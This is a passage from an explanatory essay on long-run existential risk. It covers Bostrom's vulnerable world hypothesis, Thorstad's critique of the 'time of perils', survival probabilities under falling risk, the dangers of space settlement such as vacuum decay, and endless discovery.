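If people can defend against nine kinds of attack but not a tenth, they are still vulnerable. They would then have to leave the semi-anarchic condition, which in Bostrom's view requires extremely effective policing, strong global governance, or both. He imagines everyone wearing a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, while software monitors for suspicious activity. At $140 per person, this would cost the world about $1 trillion a year. A mature civilization could do it much more cheaply, so the obstacles would be mainly political.

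Bostrom admits that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. The defenders of rapid progress add that a world government would have reason to build terrible weapons to stay stronger than any rebels, and that governments have often killed huge numbers of their own citizens. A civilization that became safe in this way might well count as mature but flawed in Bostrom's own terms.

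Ćirković adds that oppression helps create the people the police would be watching for. His example is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. He wants governments to work against totalitarian movements, partly so that fewer people will want to destroy civilization.

Shrinking the apocalyptic residual is worth doing, but it might not make civilization much safer. Suppose that 10,000 people are willing to use some weapon, and that the number needed to ruin civilization is between one and 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing people would prevent the disaster only if more than 5,000 were needed, and the probability of that is (log₁₀ 2)/4, or about 7.5%. Bostrom likewise estimates that halving the residual might reduce this kind of risk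 by 5% or 10%.

### Risk has to keep falling

Over a long enough time, a small but constant yearly risk makes a civilization's destruction almost certain. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on climate change, put the chance of human extinction at 0.1% a year. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post, notes that this implies about a 90% chance of surviving a century. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, a civilization would need a constant risk of about one in 1.4 billion a year.

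Even if the risk falls towards zero, it has to fall fast enough. The table shows the chance of survival if the risk starts at 0.1% a year.

| What happens to the yearly risk | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at 0.1% | 37% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| It falls slowly, to 1/(1,000 + *t*) after *t* years | 50% | 0.1% | One in a million |
| It halves every century | 82% | 82% | 82% |

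The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect such a fall. In *High risk, low reward*, he examines the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's future will be high for a few centuries and then become very low. Many people who worry about such catastrophes put the risk at around 20% this century. If it stayed there, humanity could expect to survive only about four more centuries, compared with nearly a thousand if the risk were 0.1% a century.

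Thorstad thinks that people who blame the present danger on powerful new technology should expect more danger from the even more powerful technology to come. Some of them hope that humanity will grow wiser, but he finds this too vague. He also doubts that uniting the world under one government would reduce the danger enough. China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a world government would be responsible for less than seven times as many people as either country's government is now. It would therefore have less than seven times as much reason to prevent a global disaster, which is far less than the hypothesis that the danger will pass requires.

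He takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model the risk is

*δ* · *C*^*ε* / *H*^*β*,

where *C* is the output of consumer goods, *H* is the output of safety, and *δ*, *ε* and *β* are constants. If *ε* and *β* are both 1, and safety output grows one percentage point a year faster than consumption, the risk falls by about 1% a year. Starting from 0.1% a year, people would then have about a 90% chance of surviving forever.

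Thorstad objects that the worst risks come from technology, not consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. People who could deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it. He adds that governments tend to spend too little on safety, because each country pays to protect everyone else.

The model also suggests a problem for mature civilizations. Safety output depends on technology and on the number of people who work on safety, so once technology stops improving, safety output can grow only if more people work on safety. Unless the total workforce kept growing, there would eventually be no more workers to move into safety, and the risk would level off, as in the first row of the table.

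Thorstad deliberately sets aside the argument that AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks. That argument resembles two of Bostrom's reasons, superintelligent foresight and solved coordination. Thorstad's doubts are therefore a strong reply to anyone who hopes that ordinary politics and economic growth will make people safe, but not to Bostrom. Even one of Thorstad's critics, in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, suspects that humanity will not survive in the long run without "a real game-changer".

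### More settlements, more danger

Settling space would protect people from local disasters. But it may not be that change, because each new settlement would also be another place where somebody could start a disaster that spreads to all the others.

Suppose that in each century a settlement has a 10% chance of a local disaster that kills everyone there, and a one-in-a-million chance of starting something that destroys every settlement. With one settlement, the chance that everyone dies in a given century is about 10%. With six, it is about seven in a million, because local disasters would have to strike all six in the same century. With a million settlements, it is 63%, nearly all of it from the disasters that spread.

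*Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, a forum post, quotes Toby Ord's point that if a civilization filled the galaxy, its 100 billion settled star systems would go through 100 billion centuries' worth of risk every century. One possible disaster is vacuum decay. Empty space might be only temporarily stable, and an experiment with enough energy might tip it into a different state. The change would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, so nobody would see it coming.

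No one knows whether vacuum decay is possible. Cosmic rays collide with more energy than any particle accelerator has achieved without triggering it, but a mature civilization might be able to reach much higher energies. The writer's estimate of the chance that dangers of this kind are real, and could destroy a galactic civilization, is little more than a guess and varies between 20% and 70% "depending on the day".

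The writer thinks that physics favours defence against most other attacks in space. For example, a civilization could surround its star system with debris to destroy anything approaching at close to the speed of light. The writer also considers limiting the resources each civilization may control, or sending the same AI systems to every star so that they all behave alike. Limits would need an enforcer powerful enough to threaten everyone, and identical AI systems could all make the same mistake.

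Other arguments against settlement concern people's behaviour more than physics. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that expansion into space would make catastrophe more likely, partly because it would give rival powers new weapons and new reasons to fight. He also worries about who would control the asteroids. *How to make the future better*, another forum post, describes how a country or company with a temporary technological lead could permanently outgrow everyone else without a war. It could claim the solar system's unowned resources and gain perhaps a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

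Whoever did this might be able to prevent attacks by anyone else, which could solve Bostrom's coordination problem but also leave everyone else without power. Settlement improves safety most if people have already agreed on how to govern it.

### If discovery never ends

If discovery never ends, people will never reach a point with few dangerous inventions left. At a steady rate of one black ball in 1,000 inventions, the chance of having drawn one passes 99% after about 4,600 inventions and keeps rising towards certainty. It would stay short of certainty only if inventions became safer quickly enough. If the chance of a black ball halved after every 1,000 inventions, there would be about a 13.5% chance of never drawing one. Ćirković's map would never be complete either, and it would have to cover new technologies before people invented them.

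But the world need not be permanently vulnerable, because people could always hope to find a defence that nobody had thought of yet. This is Deutsch's idea of safety through problem-solving. It works in the long run only if each new danger poses less risk than the last, for example because defences come sooner each time.

Vaccines are one defence that has become faster to develop. Before 2020, the fastest development of a new vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years. The first COVID vaccines reached the public less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. But it took until about the middle of 2022 for two-thirds of the world's people to receive a dose.
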